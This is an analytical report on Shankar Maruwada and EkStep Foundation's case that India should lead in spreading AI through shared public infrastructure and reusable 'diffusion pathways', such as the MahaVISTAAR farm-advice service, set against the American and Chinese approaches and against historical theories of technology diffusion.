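# Shankar Maruwada on India's path in AI compared with the United States and China

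## Who Maruwada is and what India built before AI

Shankar Maruwada is the co-founder and chief executive of EkStep Foundation, a non-profit in Bengaluru that works on shared public digital systems and on AI. He argues that a country gains more from AI by spreading its use through society than by inventing the best model. Before EkStep, he helped launch Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system, and he bases much of his case for AI on what India learned from Aadhaar and the payment and school systems that followed. He trained as an engineer but made his career in marketing and data, not in AI research.

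### From marketing to Aadhaar

Maruwada took an engineering degree at IIT Kharagpur and an MBA at IIM Ahmedabad, two of India's leading public institutes, then worked for the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. There he learned brand marketing and consumer behaviour, according to Cypher's *Shankar Maruwada* (2025), a speaker's biography from an Indian AI conference. With former colleagues he then founded Marketics, which was analysing data for corporate clients by 2002, when such work had little prestige in India. The outsourcing company WNS bought the firm in 2007. Jha's history *From Seed to Forest* (2023) is the source for much of what is known about these years. EkStep helped produce it and holds the copyright, and the account is friendly but candid about failures.

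According to Jha, Maruwada considered himself retired when he met Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, at a dinner in 2009. Nilekani told him he was too young to retire and mentioned a social project that might need his help. About a month later, Nilekani left Infosys at the prime minister's invitation to head the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), a new body that would issue Aadhaar numbers. Maruwada joined its founding team.

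MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Shankar Maruwada* gives his role there as head of demand generation and marketing, and the Cypher biography credits him with coining the name Aadhaar. An identity number has little use until most people hold one and most offices accept it, so the work required persuasion as much as engineering. This suited Maruwada, who had concluded from the sale of Marketics that value depends on the buyer and that "there is nothing called intrinsic value", as he told Jha. In 2014 he managed Nilekani's campaign for a seat in Parliament. Nilekani lost, and several Aadhaar veterans around the two men began looking for something else to do together.

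### What Aadhaar and UPI do

Aadhaar is the best-known piece of what Indians call digital public infrastructure (DPI), meaning shared digital systems that public bodies and private firms can build on. CSIS's *Unpacking the Concept of Digital Public Infrastructure* lists identity, payments and data exchange as the three core components. Sanjay Jain, who directs DPI work at the Gates Foundation, compared DPI to a road when he spoke to Devex, an international development news outlet.

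The road comparison helps because the shared part of Aadhaar is narrow. Each person has a 12-digit number linked to biometric data, and the system does little beyond confirming that people are who they claim to be. The more useful services are built on top of it. IE University's *India's DPI Success* mentions customer verification, digital signatures and document repositories, which public agencies and private companies offer without having to build their own identity systems. It also quotes Nilekani, who says that Aadhaar "by itself could only prove your identity" and that the gains came from connecting it to other programmes. Fortune (2025) reported that the system had authenticated identities more than 164 billion times by December 2025.

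UPI, the Unified Payments Interface, divides the work of payments in a similar way. Banks keep the accounts, private firms compete to make the apps, and all of them share a network that moves money instantly. A customer can pay a shopkeeper who uses a different bank and a different app. UPI took four years to get from concept to launch in 2016, but by 2019 private firms' apps accounted for most of its use, according to GovInsider's *The Centre for Digital Public Infrastructure to launch DPI-as-a-Packaged-Solution*. Fortune put the volume at roughly 20 billion transactions a month in late 2025.

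Most governments are familiar with the alternative, in which each ministry buys its own complete system from a supplier and the systems cannot exchange data. Each ministry depends on its supplier for every small upgrade. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) calls this vendor lock-in and contrasts it with interoperability, the principle that systems from different makers can work together through common standards.

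In *Digital Public Goods for Education*, Maruwada (2023) described DPI as solutions and systems that make "essential society-wide functions and services" possible. He added that it should be a public good that enables private-sector growth, prevents digital monopolies and safeguards people's rights and freedoms. These last points are hopes, which a particular system may not meet. A country could build a shared payment network and still find that one app had most of the customers, or build an identity system and guard the data badly. Each system has to be checked separately, and the usage figures above aren't enough to do that because they count transactions.

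### EkStep, from textbooks to AI

The idea for EkStep came from Nilekani's wife Rohini, a philanthropist who had worked in education for some fifteen years. In 2014 the couple visited edX, the online-course venture of Harvard and MIT, and she wondered whether something like it could serve Indian primary-school children. The Nilekanis set aside $10 million a year, brought in Maruwada as co-founder and chief executive, and incorporated the foundation in February 2015. Its target was to improve learning opportunities for 200 million children in five years. ("Ek" is Hindi for "one", so the name means one step.)

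The first attempts were much smaller. Jha describes a team that celebrated when it reached 1,000 children, and again at 10,000 in 2016 with a personalised learning app called Genie. Genie was still growing, but parents saw lessons on a phone as a supplement to school and textbooks. So the team stopped treating the app as its main product and put QR codes in the textbooks. A pupil or teacher who scans the code beside a chapter gets digital material on that chapter, and nobody has to change the book, the syllabus or the classroom. Maruwada calls this "Plus One" thinking, and he told Jha that abandoning Genie was one of "the most courageous decisions we took".

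The codes relied on Sunbird, a set of open-source software components. India's education ministry used it to build DIKSHA, a free national platform for schools that opened in 2017. DIKSHA holds courses, quizzes, teacher training and textbook content, and each state decides which parts to use and for what. Sunbird is designed so that a state can replace any component it dislikes with its own. EkStep decided early on to keep to 25 or 30 people and left nearly all the coding to about a dozen partner firms. This division of work is relevant to its later AI projects, in which EkStep describes its role as bringing organisations together.

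In his 2023 article, Maruwada wrote that DIKSHA had reached around 180 million students and seven million teachers, with more than sixty billion minutes of use over five years. Jha attributes about the same sixty billion minutes to 2020 alone, the year schools closed, so the five-year figure is the more cautious one. Both sources are close to the project, and Maruwada sat on the DIKSHA committee. Neither figure shows that children learned more. On learning outcomes, Jha makes the much weaker claim that children now have more options.

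EkStep came to AI through its work on language. Indian schools teach in more than twenty regional languages, and a system that works only in English or Hindi leaves out a large part of the country. The foundation funded AI4Bharat, a laboratory at IIT Madras that produces open data, models and tools for Indian languages. According to the investment firm Marcellus, AI4Bharat's work powers Bhashini, the government's translation service.

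After that EkStep moved into AI services. In an interview for StratNewsGlobal's *From Aadhaar to AI*, EkStep director David Menezes said that the foundation handed DIKSHA over to the government in 2021 and applied the same approach to new fields once generative AI became widely available in 2023. One result is a reading and arithmetic programme in government schools in the states of Telangana and Karnataka. A computer listens to a child read aloud, flags mispronounced words and makes the next passage harder or easier. The programme can run offline because many of the schools have poor connections. Advice services for crop and dairy farmers followed, starting in the state of Maharashtra. Menezes said the aim was a public layer for AI, like Aadhaar for identity and UPI for payments, on which any institution, start-up or government department could build.

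This route differs from those of the two leading AI powers. In the United States, a few private companies compete to build frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. In China, the state steers development. India starts from shared infrastructure and from the uses people have for AI, and Nilekani told the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that the country should aim to be the "use case capital of the world", as Voice&Data reported. Vinay Kwatra, India's ambassador in Washington, was blunter in September, telling a forum in Seattle that what works there and in the Bay Area will not work in India, according to the news agency IANS (2026). This comparison of the three countries is rough, because India also builds its own models. Five Indian-built foundation models launched at the February summit, according to AIM Media House's *How Cypher Hosted India’s Sovereign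 LLM Conversation Before It Became National Policy* (2026). Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, told a Carnegie Endowment podcast that frontier research against diffusion is the wrong debate, because India needs both. Maruwada did not draw the three-way comparison at the summit. He compared Britain with France and the United States with Germany in earlier industrial revolutions, and did not mention China.

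### The record of his views

Maruwada has published little on AI under his own name. His two policy papers are about DPI. *Fast-Tracking Development* (Mukherjee and Maruwada, 2021) sets out a "building blocks" approach to public digital goods, and the 2023 article quoted above is about schools. Most of the rest is spoken. He discussed DIKSHA on Talking Digital Public Infrastructure's *India's DPI in Education Journey with Shankar Maruwada* and EkStep's education work on Policy Talk's *Technology in every textbook* (2023). An International Monetary Fund podcast, *AI’s Leg Up for the Learning Poor* (2023), is closer to the subject because he discussed AI as a help to teachers. There is also a video of his fireside chat at the ASU+GSV Summit with Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder of AI4Bharat. He was a speaker at the 2025 Cypher conference, but its page on him has a biography and no text of a talk.

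The fullest text of his views on AI is therefore the transcript of a one-hour session, Digital Watch's *Building Population-Scale Digital Public Infrastructure for AI* (2026). At the India AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026, Maruwada chaired a panel of three: Irina Ghose of the AI company Anthropic, Brazil's minister for public-service innovation Esther Dweck, and Trevor Mundel of the Gates Foundation. He speaks about 1,400 words, many of them in questions to the others. As moderator, he states his views in a few sentences and moves on. Nobody on the panel pressed him for evidence or asked what would change his mind, so the transcript shows what he believes but little about how he would defend it.

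The transcript also needs careful handling because software produced it. EkStep appears as "X-Step" and "Aikstep", Maruwada once becomes "Maruwala", and "definition is everywhere" should clearly read "diffusion is everywhere". The summary and lists of "arguments" that Digital Watch prints around the transcript are also machine-made and are worse, so only the words in the transcript itself are safe to attribute to him. The added material credits Maruwada with a point about "universal adapters", although that phrase was Ghose's. It also reports that he and Mundel disagreed over speed and safety, when Maruwada had only asked Mundel where to draw the line.

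Much more is on record from the people around him and from the EkStep Foundation. Nilekani opened the same session with a speech, and the foundation set out its position at length in *100 AI Diffusion Pathways by 2030* (2026), a note with no named individual author. Their views overlap a great deal with Maruwada's, so it is easy to credit him with things he has not been recorded as saying. For example, the foundation estimates in its note that technology makes up only about 30 per cent of the work of a successful AI deployment, and Menezes gave a similar figure for the AI model alone, but Maruwada did not use either figure at the summit.

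## Why he puts spreading AI ahead of inventing it

A lot of money has gone into chips, data centres and new AI models, but organisations have found it hard to adopt AI at scale. Maruwada and Chitkara (2025) made that complaint in *AI adoption at scale is hard. Just look at India*, published in Fortune two months before the Delhi summit. At the summit, Maruwada supported it with a theory of history.

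In a session transcribed by Digital Watch, Maruwada said that France was better at inventing than Britain in the first industrial revolution, yet Britain won. In the second, he said, Britain out-invented the United States in steel and Germany did so in chemistry, yet the United States won. He called diffusion the "missing ingredient", meaning that the winner had spread the benefits of technology through its whole economy and society.

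These examples support Maruwada's advice for India only if three claims are true. First, spreading technology must have decided the earlier contests more than inventing it did. Second, AI must be the same kind of technology as steam and electricity. Third, a country that doesn't lead in AI models must still be able to build the means of spreading AI. Maruwada stated only the first claim outright. He implied the second through his analogy, and the third follows from how he defines diffusion.

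The advice is more Nilekani's than Maruwada's. The day before Maruwada's panel, Nilekani predicted in a talk with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that India would lead on diffusion (Digital Watch, *Fireside Conversation* transcript, 2026). Maruwada spoke of diffusion across many countries and continents, and didn't tell India to beat anyone.

### What decided the industrial revolutions

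Maruwada named no source, but his examples resemble those in the work of Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, whose research EkStep Foundation cited in its note the following month. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding focuses on general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most sectors and combine well with other inventions. He argues against the idea that a country rises by dominating a fast-growing new industry such as cotton or chemicals.

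A technology of this kind raises a country's productivity only once ordinary firms in many industries adopt it. To do that, they need many people who know enough engineering to apply and adapt it. Ding calls the education and training that produce these people "skill infrastructure", and he thinks it matters more than a small group of brilliant inventors.

In Britain, the skills came partly from mechanics' institutes, which held lectures at night. Ding told ChinaTalk that Britain industrialised faster than France and the Netherlands because iron machinery and mechanisation spread gradually through its whole economy, and that cotton textiles get too much credit. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the leading chemists, while American firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts and applied basic chemical processes across many industries. A century later, Japan dominated consumer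 electronics, but computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, and Japan never caught up. Ding also tests his theory statistically, comparing software-engineering education with computer use across a larger group of countries.

So serious scholarship supports the historical claim, though Maruwada's version simplifies the history. Ding compares Britain and France on adoption, and his argument doesn't depend on France having "invented better", which is hard to argue of a century in which Newcomen and Watt built their steam engines in Britain. Ding also told a podcast from the think tank ECIPE (2025) that his book is not a complete account of Britain's rise, but a study of how technology drove it, if it did.

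Other scholars doubt this narrower claim, or its usefulness. The fullest exchange is *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of four reviews with a reply from Ding. David Kang thinks Japan fell short for simpler reasons, because it had far fewer people than the United States and had grown too comfortable to reform. China has four times the American population, so he calculates that it needs only a quarter of American output per head to match the size of the American economy. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, since its output per head peaked at about 85 per cent of the American figure and its whole economy at 71 per cent. China's economy is now at around 65 per cent. If Kang is right, population explains some of what Ding credits to diffusion. That would favour India because of its large population, but it would not support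 Maruwada's programme.

Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works only in hindsight. Electricity is now clearly a general-purpose technology, but a government choosing what to support can't wait fifty years to learn whether a new technology is one too. He also finds the book "devoid of politics", with no account of who loses when a technology spreads. Ding accepted that this needs more work and said that diffusion policies are at a political disadvantage because they help many people a little, whereas support for one favoured industry creates a smaller group with a stronger interest in defending it.

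EkStep also draws a lesson from Ding's account of the electric dynamo, which took about fifty years to produce widespread economic gains. It says each adopter had to rediscover how to organise work around electricity, and calls the delay "a failure of knowledge sharing". The best-known study of the delay, the economist Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), supports only part of this explanation. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines, and gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the flow of work. But David put much of the delay down to cost, because the old factories still ran and scrapping them didn't pay.

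Shared know-how would have helped with redesigning factories, but not with the old buildings that were still usable. AI may spread more easily, since advising a farmer by phone requires no new factory. But government departments have old systems and habits that can be as hard to replace as belts and shafts.

The history also fits India less well than it fits the United States. Ding studies great powers, and Britain and America were already technically strong when they pulled ahead. Their cases show at most that leading in invention isn't enough, not that a much poorer country can win by spreading what others have invented.

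### Whether AI is another electricity

At the fireside talk, Nilekani said that "everybody agrees" AI is like a general-purpose technology, and compared it to fire and electricity. He is surely right about how widely it can be used, but the comparison is more doubtful on speed and on who gets the gains. Unlike a steam engine, an AI system that does research can help build its successor, and its owner gets the results first. In the roundtable, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise a related point when they ask whether AI is unique because it could replace workers at an accelerating rate and drive its own spread.

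In the fireside talk, Amodei said that AI models were already very good at software engineering, and that use of Anthropic's model Claude had doubled in India in four months. If AI keeps spreading at anything like that pace, latecomers may have much less time than the fifty years they had with the dynamo.

Indian writers have raised the same worry. Open Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI is spreading faster than ownership of it, and that the United States and China are gathering the computing power, capital and research needed to capture most of the profits. Founding Fuel's *India’s AI Gambit* criticises Indian policymakers for largely avoiding the debate about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most kinds of thinking. It calls their caution understandable but possibly "shortsighted".

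At the summit, Maruwada said he liked Amodei's image of a country of geniuses living in data centres, and asked the audience to think about what such a country would do. He then mentioned Amodei's estimate that it was two or three years away, said "but till we reach there", and asked Trevor Mundell of the Gates Foundation why so few AI pilots in health had grown into lasting services.

This plan makes sense for the meantime, because clinics need working services whether or not the geniuses arrive, but it barely addresses what happens afterwards. If they arrive in 2028 or 2029, two or three years after February 2026, that will be before EkStep's 2030 deadline for its hundred pathways. By then AI might do much of the organising that a pathway is supposed to teach, or it might make trusted institutions more valuable by giving them much more to put to use. Maruwada did not say which he expects.

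Amodei gave him some support, however. He told Nilekani that even if the technology stopped improving, its economic effect could become much greater, because companies take time to adopt things and the developing world takes longer. Amodei sells the models, so he has an incentive to say that most of their value is still to come. But if he is right that adoption is slow, work to speed it up is useful at any level of capability, and more useful as the models improve. When he wondered aloud whether India could grow by 20 or 25 per cent a year, Nilekani replied that he would be happy with 10.

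### What Maruwada means by diffusion

Maruwada defined diffusion as "the spread of know-how, trust and institutional capability" that lets organisations adopt AI safely and sustainably. He told the panel that he did not mean awareness or access, so millions of people could have a chatbot on their phones without much diffusion in his sense. For a crop-advice service, diffusion might mean an agriculture department that can keep its data current, farmers who have reason to believe the advice, and staff who know what to do when it is wrong.

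A country can have all of that without having trained a leading model, so the claim that India can spread AI while trailing in model development is partly true by definition. Maruwada described the infrastructure he wants as "shared rails that compress learning curves, cost and risk". Some routes would use proprietary models and others a country's own, and he left the choice to the adopter.

He explained the sharing by comparing Maharashtra, the state where the farm-advice work began, to Edmund Hillary on the first ascent of Everest. He said it would be "rather stupid" for Hillary to come down, remove his path and tell everyone else to find their own. To show where diffusion ends, he asked the audience to raise their hands if they used the payment system UPI and to keep them up if they knew how it worked, and hands came down. He said a technology has spread when it is boring and people no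 longer think of it as technology, as with spectacles, which were magical five hundred years ago.

Maruwada's approach overlaps with Ding's theory, but Ding wants a country to train engineers in large numbers, while Maruwada wants to package experience so that each new adopter has less to work out. India has some of both. NYU DRI's *The AI Systems Race Runs Through India* argues that India's big IT firms, including Tata Consultancy Services, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech, make Indian AI projects more likely to get past the pilot stage. These firms fit global cloud and AI systems into the work of companies and governments. They are good evidence that a country can be skilled at installing technology it did not invent, although a country that relies on foreign models can also lose access to them or pay too much.

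### The comparison with the United States and China

The contrast between India and the two leading AI powers comes mainly from the people around Maruwada. Nilekani thinks India should focus on using AI in education, healthcare and agriculture instead of competing only to build frontier models, Voice&Data reported. ThePrint's *How India uses AI to empower the next billion users* reports that before the summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi told Indian start-ups not to simply copy the technological path of developed economies. In Seattle, Ambassador Kwatra gave the example of a small grocer who would pay 300 rupees a month for AI only if it was useful to the shop, IANS reported.

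IANS's *India focusing on AI for good amid US-China rivalry* (2026) describes the United States as leading in frontier models, China as leading in robotics and AI built into hardware, and India, Indonesia and Vietnam as pursuing more modest development goals. But China, like India, also cares about adoption. In August 2025, its State Council issued a national plan called "AI Plus" to put AI to work in industry, public services and government. The plan aims for AI agents and new smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

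The Goan's *India’s AI pivot* (2026) summarises a newspaper column in which V. Anantha Nageswaran, the government's chief economic adviser, and Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog credit China with the lead in system-wide deployment. They still see an opening for India in its digital public infrastructure, its many small businesses and its need for services in local languages. But they warn that fragmented governance, departments that don't share data and weak delivery to end users could hold the country back. These are problems with spreading AI, which is supposed to be India's strength.

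The United States is also trying to spread AI. Kuehn (2026), in *Why Technology Alliances Matter*, notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan ties American leadership to the worldwide spread of American technology. ISAS (2026), a South Asia research institute in Singapore, describes the United States and China as racing to adopt AI as well as develop it, with companies such as Palantir and Baidu moving quickly into commercial and military uses. Ding's own forecast also complicates Maruwada's argument. In 2024, Ding judged that the United States was better placed than China to build the skills required for AI, so the country with many of the best models might also be the one that spreads them best.

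India isn't the only country trying to spread AI, but its method is distinctive. American companies want customers for their own products, and China's plan sets national targets from the top. India wants a shared public layer, as with Aadhaar and UPI, for users many of whom have very little money to spend. This approach may suit poorer countries better than either alternative.

### A hopeful word

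In *India & the Olympics of AI*, an essay for Harvard's Ash Center, McKey asks what governments mean when they promise diffusion. They might mean the number of people who can use AI tools, the number of local entrepreneurs building on them, or the share of the economy that uses AI. McKey thinks the word appeals partly because it is vague and hopeful. Building frontier models looks like a race with one winner, whereas one country's success in using AI needn't hurt another's. But India also has strategic reasons to become the place where the world tries out AI, and McKey notes that being a teacher, as India wishes to be, also brings power.

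Maruwada's argument has the same double meaning. His historical examples are about countries that won and lost, but his Everest story is about leaving the path open for everyone. If the know-how spreads as easily as he hopes, any lead India gains by creating it will be short. India might still gain influence, or business for its companies, but he didn't argue this.

Maruwada has a good reply to the charge of vagueness. His definition requires more than access, so a count of users or downloads would not satisfy it. It also suggests a practical test of whether an organisation can run, correct and pay for its AI service after the experts who set it up have left. Trust is harder to measure, and the historian Victor Seow asks in the roundtable who decides what counts as successful uptake. Governments tend to count what is easy to count. The Delhi summit, for example, set a Guinness World Record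 for collecting more than 250,000 pledges on responsible AI.

McKey's other objection is harder to answer. Speakers at the summit often described wider access to AI as "democratization", but authoritarian governments can also spread AI quickly, and in a democracy rapid deployment can concentrate power and move faster than public debate. Know-how and institutional capability would help a surveillance agency as much as a farm-advice service. Maruwada's definition does require organisations to adopt AI safely, which the summit's joint declaration did not. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, counted 15 references to AI safety in the declaration from the first such summit, in Britain in 2023, and none in the Delhi text, which both the United States and China endorsed.

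## Starting from use cases and taking them to other countries

Maruwada's rule is to start with a task that matters to particular people and then find technology that can do it. According to the Digital Watch transcript, he told the Delhi panel that technology becomes "a good slave to a very powerful cause" when there is a strong use case in mind. Saurabh Garg, the senior civil servant in India's statistics ministry, made a similar point in the next session, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Collaborative AI Network* (2026). He said that without use cases, AI is "something like a solution in search of a problem".

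Kapoor and Lall (2026), in *AI Adoption Journey for Population Scale*, define a use case as "a commitment to improve a specific outcome for a specific person". Both work for EkStep or its People+ai initiative, and Carnegie India published the article. "Deploy a chatbot" doesn't qualify, because a use case must name the user, what that user needs to trust the system, the problem it solves, and how it will expand from a pilot to the whole population. The article opens with a government department whose AI assistant does well in a trial. A month later, staff are still running the old process alongside it, and supervisors are nervous about who is responsible for mistakes.

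Aadhaar fits the rule less well than Maruwada suggests, since many of its most useful services came after the identity number. His rule works better as advice to a ministry choosing its next project than as an account of how India's digital systems developed.

Maruwada's show of hands about UPI reflects his view that successful technology should become boring. That test suits payments better than advice, because an AI service can become boring before it becomes reliable. A shopkeeper sees at once whether the money has arrived, but a farmer who gets the wrong pesticide dose may not find out until the crop fails, and may then blame the weather.

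Maruwada said many adopters treat AI like ordinary software, which they buy finished and then leave alone. With AI, the purchase "is just the start", because use produces data that improves the models, and better models improve the service and attract more use. He asked, without answering, how adopters would keep investing after procurement. Esther Dweck, the Brazilian minister on the panel, had already described part of the difficulty. She said civil servants choose the lowest price and the lowest risk because they fear the auditors, so her ministry is trying to judge purchases by their outcomes and to accept some failures.

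Maruwada's cycle also requires somebody to record which of the model's answers were right. Without those records, even a million questions about yellow leaves do little to improve the model.

### The 30 per cent figure

Kapoor and Lall's Use Case Adoption Framework compares deployments to separate what is specific to each from the work that recurs across them. It lists five recurring needs: usable data, language support, voice, changes to people's jobs, and guardrails with clear accountability. An organisation that meets one of these needs can produce something others can use. In an Atlantic Council (2026) article, Kapoor, Trisha Ray and Keyzom Massally give the example of Crane AI Labs, a Ugandan start-up. Crane adapted a small Google model with help from Swahili experts, then built a test of Ugandan cultural knowledge that the British government added to its AI evaluation library.

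EkStep Foundation's March 2026 note estimates that technology is about 30 per cent of the work and credits the estimate to this framework. It says a review of hundreds of use cases under the framework found that data, language, staff, accountability and organisational alignment made up the other 70 per cent. The note refers readers to Kapoor and Lall's article, but the article contains neither the split nor a count of cases. EkStep doesn't explain in the note whether the percentages measure money, staff time or the number of obstacles, or how they were scored.

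A similar split is common in management consulting. Prosus, a technology investor, cites Boston Consulting Group's rule that successful organisations put 10 per cent of their effort into algorithms, 20 per cent into data and technology, and 70 per cent into people and processes. This is also a 30/70 split, but BCG counts data with the technology, while EkStep counts it with everything else. The two figures are therefore not evidence for each other, and there is no evidence that EkStep took its figure from BCG.

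Most of the work plausibly lies outside the model, but the 30 per cent figure is best read as a rule of thumb. It comes from an organisation that works mostly on the other 70 per cent, and a ministry shouldn't use it to divide a budget.

### What a pathway contains

If the same problems recur, it makes sense for the first adopter to write down how it dealt with them. EkStep's diffusion pathway requires both a playbook and a toolkit. The playbook explains step by step who had to take part, which design choices mattered and how the builders kept the trust of the institutions involved. The toolkit contains resources the next adopter can use directly, such as code, data-governance templates, procurement strategies, performance tests, training materials and safety guardrails.

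A case study describes what one organisation did, while a pathway should set out what the next organisation would need to do and supply some of the parts. EkStep has also collaborated on a casebook on AI in education, produced after a review of more than 270 applications from 14 countries (Central Square Foundation, 2026). Such a collection can give a ministry ideas, but EkStep judges a pathway by whether it makes the next deployment easier.

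The pages on what went wrong would probably be the most valuable, and they may be the hardest to get. EkStep asks contributors to document their failures and asks those who use a pathway to add their own experience. But the officials Dweck described fear for their jobs if an auditor finds a mistake, so they have little reason to publish their mistakes.

### Nine months, three months, three weeks

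The main evidence for pathways comes from farming. A farmer in Maharashtra can ask MahaVISTAAR about pests, prices or the weather by voice or text. According to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026), the service translates the question if necessary, searches sources such as research institutes and the agriculture department, and sends a short answer suited to the farmer's village or district. The answer includes its sources. MahaVISTAAR belongs to Open AgriNet, which Maruwada described as "just a group of organizations coming together", each with part of the solution.

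EkStep says Maharashtra took nine months to build the service with 30 partner organisations. They had to build data pipelines, make the system work across Marathi dialects and catch errors such as wrong dosage advice. Ethiopia's Agricultural Transformation Institute then built a comparable service in three months, and Amul, the Indian dairy cooperative, took three weeks to launch Sarlaben, which advises farmers about their cattle. Nilekani gives the same timings, but both he and EkStep promote the project.

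Amul's three weeks was about 92 per cent shorter than nine months (about 39 weeks). EkStep's figure for Amul, "97% faster", is too high, as it would mean a launch in little more than a week. The "over 90%" elsewhere in the note is correct, as is the 67 per cent for Ethiopia.

The comparison is a bigger problem than the slip, because the three projects differed in much more than what their builders knew beforehand. Amul is a single cooperative that handles two billion milk transactions a year, so it presumably had good records of its farmers before it started. Maharashtra had to bring together several government bodies, data providers and research institutions. Advice on cattle is also narrower than advice on crops, prices and weather. Nilekani said Amul acted at the prime minister's request, which usually speeds up approvals. AI models were also improving throughout the period.

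The development times may also have been measured to different stages. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *In India, Language Is AI's Next Infrastructure Challenge* reports that the nine months covered "building and stabilizing" MahaVISTAAR, while EkStep describes Sarlaben as running within three weeks, and a service can be running long before it is stable.

EkStep says the later adopters were "better informed, not necessarily better resourced". Ethiopia is the more persuasive case, because a government in another country did a similar job. Reusing software and known designs must have saved it some time, though one example isn't enough to tell how much. A better test would be to give the pathway to a new team, without help from the original builders, and compare that team with a similar one that started from nothing.

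### Use and benefit

In February 2026 Nilekani said 2.5 million farmers had downloaded MahaVISTAAR. In March EkStep wrote that more than 3 million of Maharashtra's 16 million farmers used it. By June it had 4 million users, according to the state's agriculture minister, Dattatray Bharane, whose speech appears in IANS's *Maharashtra's Rs 36,585 Cr Loan Waiver & New Farm Tech* (2026). Bharane added that an automated telephone system had delivered 15.6 million advisory calls. In August the World Bank counted more than 3 million downloads.

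These numbers measure different things. A farmer can download the app and never open it, and the number of automated calls shows how much advice the state sent out, not whether anyone followed it. The figure of 3.6 million beside Sarlaben in EkStep's note counts the farmers in the Amul system, not those who have used the service. Irina Ghose of Anthropic told the panel that AI services seldom fail suddenly, and that people gradually stop using them. A running total of downloads would not show that decline, because it can only rise.

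None of these counts shows that farmers harvested or earned more. Finding out would require comparing similar farmers with and without the service, because incomes in Maharashtra will change for many other reasons. For example, in the same speech Bharane announced debt relief for 5.6 million farmers and described preparations for a dry season. Kapoor and Lall ask what "measurable improvement" any use case brings, and for a farm-advice service the obvious measures are yields, losses and costs.

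Amul has 1,400 vets for its 3.6 million farmers, or about one for every 2,600, so even modest advice could help a farmer who would otherwise get none.

### A hundred pathways by 2030

The plan to take this method abroad was new when Nilekani announced it in February. Kapoor told the follow-on session that some of the people involved had met only a couple of weeks earlier, after reading Ding's book on how technologies spread. Their target was 100 pathways by 2030.

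The earlier copy of EkStep Foundation's note lists eleven founders:

- the governments of Ethiopia, Italy and Kenya
- the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP)
- Anthropic, the Google Foundation and the Gates Foundation
- Qhala, a Kenyan technology firm
- Carnegie India and the Observer Research Foundation, both think tanks
- EkStep itself

A later copy adds IIIT-B, a technology institute in Bengaluru, bringing the total to twelve, but "eleven" still appears in other places. Neither list includes India's government or Maharashtra's. Separately, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in India's IT ministry, said India would share its AI models with developing countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India to Open Its AI Tools to the Global South* (2025). "If you can do it in India, you can do it practically anywhere else", Krishnan said.

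The precedent is digital public infrastructure (DPI). Nilekani compared the new target with "50 in five", a campaign to bring DPI to 50 countries in five years. About 40 countries have some version of DPI, according to the MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East article. Dweck said Brazil is testing a technology developed in India in two pilots, one for rural credit and one for checking internet users' ages while protecting their privacy. This shows that other governments want what India has built, but farm advice is harder to export than a payment system because good answers depend on local soil, crops and speech.

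A pathway counts towards the hundred once another organisation could use it as "a genuine starting point", and the coalition has promised a public repository to record progress. The target therefore counts guides, and the coalition could reach it even if few organisations ever followed one. The number of second and third adopters would be a better measure of whether the guides are used. Kapoor and Lall similarly urge governments to count use cases that work reliably in production instead of pilots.

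To finish 100 pathways by the end of 2030, the coalition would have needed to complete one about every two and a half weeks from the start. EkStep said in March that several were live and that MahaVISTAAR was the best documented, but it is unclear how many the coalition had finished by late 2026. Nilekani continued to make the general case, arguing in August that value in AI would shift to applications (IANS, *India to Lead AI Revolution*, 2026) and predicting in October that India would lead in bringing AI to people (Prokerala, *India will lead in how AI is diffused, delivered*, 2026). In September the Gates Foundation committed $1 billion to "equitable AI" (Hindustan Times, *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to help build and deliver equitable AI*, 2026), though the money may not go to pathways.

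Farm advice has also spread within India. The central government's Bharat-VISTAAR platform has a voice assistant for farmers, according to Indian Cooperative's *'Bharati AI' Offers One-Call Farm Advice* (2026). The Telugu-language outlet Andhrajyothy (2026) reported that in November the state of Telangana moved to offer the platform's services in Telugu. Bharat-VISTAAR would be a large example of reuse if its builders worked from Maharashtra's pathway, but the similar name doesn't prove that they did.

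### Open spread and fixed paths

Maruwada admitted that the phrase "diffusion pathways" contains a tension, because diffusion goes everywhere while a pathway is fixed. He thought this tension "needs to be there" and called it a challenge to solve quickly.

Trevor Mundel of the Gates Foundation had just offered an answer. He said the sponsors of thousands of small, well-meant AI pilots were approaching the ministries of agriculture, health, education and finance separately, each trying to lay its own digital foundations. The Gates Foundation is therefore backing "scaling hubs" with the governments of Rwanda, Nigeria and Senegal, and soon Kenya. It supplies money that the governments can use to expand existing pilots nationwide. Mundel said he wanted to channel diffusion without inhibiting it. But a hub has to choose which pilots to back, and expanding a bad one nationwide costs more than a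 failed pilot.

Even Maharashtra, which created the first path, keeps starting new ones. In June 2026 its chief minister launched a separate app that sends farmers alerts about irrigation, fertiliser and pests, according to Kanchwala's *Maharashtra CM Devendra Fadnavis Launches 'Smart Farming' App To Help Farmers* (2026). Prokerala's *Maharashtra to implement project on AI and 'Digital Twin Learning'* (2026) reports that in August he ordered a trial of AI crop advice for 10,000 farmers, using satellites, drones and sensors. The newer tools may do things that MahaVISTAAR can't, but a farmer could end up with three official sources of advice that disagree.

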